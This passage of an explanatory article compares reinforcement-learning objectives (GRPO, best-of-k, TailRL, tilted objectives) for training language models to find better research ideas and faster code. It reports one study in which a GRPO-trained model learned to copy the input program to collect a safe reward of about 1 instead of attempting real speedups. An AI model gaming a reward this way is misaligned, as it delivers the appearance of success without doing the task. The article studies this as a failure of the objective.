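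A fairer comparison used GPT-5 for both search and independent sampling, with 240 ideas each. Search found substantially better pre-training recipes, so feedback through the prompt helped even without training. But feedback didn't guarantee continued exploration. Sonnet found early that a simpler update rule beat standard GRPO, reached its best score in round two, and kept using that finding in every later round. GPT-5 also levelled off early, and only Opus showed a clear benefit from more rounds. The paper doesn't measure how diverse the search's ideas were.

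The top scores may also be somewhat inflated. The highest of several hundred noisy results is partly due to luck, and Si and colleagues didn't test whether the top-scoring ideas work on other datasets or at larger scales.

### Training for the best of several attempts

If the best result is what matters, training can aim for it directly. A best-of-k objective, also called max@k, is the expected highest reward among k samples:

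J_k = E[max(r₁, …, r_k)]

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case k = 1. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) explain the resulting credit as an expected improvement. An output earns credit equal to the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 other samples, or zero if it doesn't beat them.

When k = 8 and a model nearly always proposes the easy idea from the earlier example, the other seven samples almost certainly include a score of 0.50, so another easy success adds nothing. A success with the hard idea raises the best score by 0.15. The hard idea now gains probability, but it doesn't take over, because an occasional easy proposal makes it less likely that all eight samples fail. The best mixture is about 80% hard and 20% easy, with an expected best score of 0.63.

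For rewards of 0 or 1, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the effect on the exponential tilt. The best policy has the usual form, but the penalty weight β becomes

β_eff = β / (k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹)

where p is the trained model's success rate. With k = 8 and a success rate of 5%, the effective penalty is about a sixth of β, so training pushes hard toward the rare successes. At a success rate of 50%, it is 16 times β, and the pressure to narrow further is weak.

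This makes best-of-k useful for preserving rare successes, but it doesn't reward variety itself. If each idea received the same score every time it was run, a model that proposed only the best idea would maximise both the average and the best of k. The objective favours a mixture in the example only because runs can fail.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing k by combining the objectives for every k. Its method, TailRL, divides the credit for reaching each reward level among the samples that reach it. For example, if 115 ideas in a group of 128 score 0.50, one scores 0.65 and the rest fail, TailRL gives each of the 115 a weight of about 0.004 and the best idea a weight of 0.154. It then subtracts the group's average weight from each.

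One test of TailRL used a problem much like the choice between easy and hard ideas. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to rewrite slow programs to run faster, with a reward equal to the speedup for correct programs and zero for incorrect ones. Before training, 74.4% of its attempts were wrong and only 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO, the model learned to copy the input program, which safely earns a reward of about 1. Even the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of 0.98, no improvement on the original program. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 averaged 7.7. The average reward was also much higher, at 2.92, although more attempts failed.

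Research experiments would be a harder test for TailRL because its theory assumes that the same output always earns the same reward. Two runs of the same research idea can score differently because of random initial weights or a different implementation, so a method that gives most of the credit to the top score could reinforce a lucky run. Repeating the best experiments would reduce this risk but take more computing time.

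Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, combined an objective that favours high scores with a form of evolutionary search. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time, using the objective log E[exp(cR)]. A small c makes this close to training on the average reward, and a very large c makes it close to training on the maximum. They also let the model start from its earlier solutions, favouring the promising ones. Their tests on code for GPUs separate the two changes:

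| Training objective | Best running time from scratch | Best running time when reusing earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 μs | 2,061 μs |
| Average reward | 5,329 μs | 1,986 μs |
| Favouring high rewards | 5,274 μs | 1,203 μs |

The best human solution took 1,371 μs. Changing the objective barely reduced the running time when every attempt started from scratch, as in Si and colleagues' training. When attempts could reuse earlier ones, the same change cut the running time by about 40%. These are single runs on one problem, but they suggest that replacing GRPO's objective might not be enough to improve the best research ideas.

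A strong preference for high scores can also narrow the search. *CURIO* (2026), which uses the same kind of objective, warns that a larger c may reduce exploration of promising directions that score poorly at first. For example, a new model architecture might need several rounds of adjustment before it beats a well-tuned old one.

The test closest to research ideation is *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), which trains a model while it searches for better solutions to small machine-learning and game-playing tasks. Across three tasks, the average normalised score was 0.21 with a reward for beating the starting solution, and 1.03 with a graded reward that gave full marks only for reaching the top 30% of past scores. That threshold rises as the model improves, so a safe idea eventually stops earning full marks, but the reward is not a best-of-k objective.

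None of these studies tests a best-of-k objective on open-ended research ideas written in ordinary language. Si and colleagues' setup would allow a direct test that changes only the formula for the advantages and keeps the model, prompts and implementer the same. Tracking the number of method families as well as the best score would show whether the model was still exploring or had converged on a better idea.
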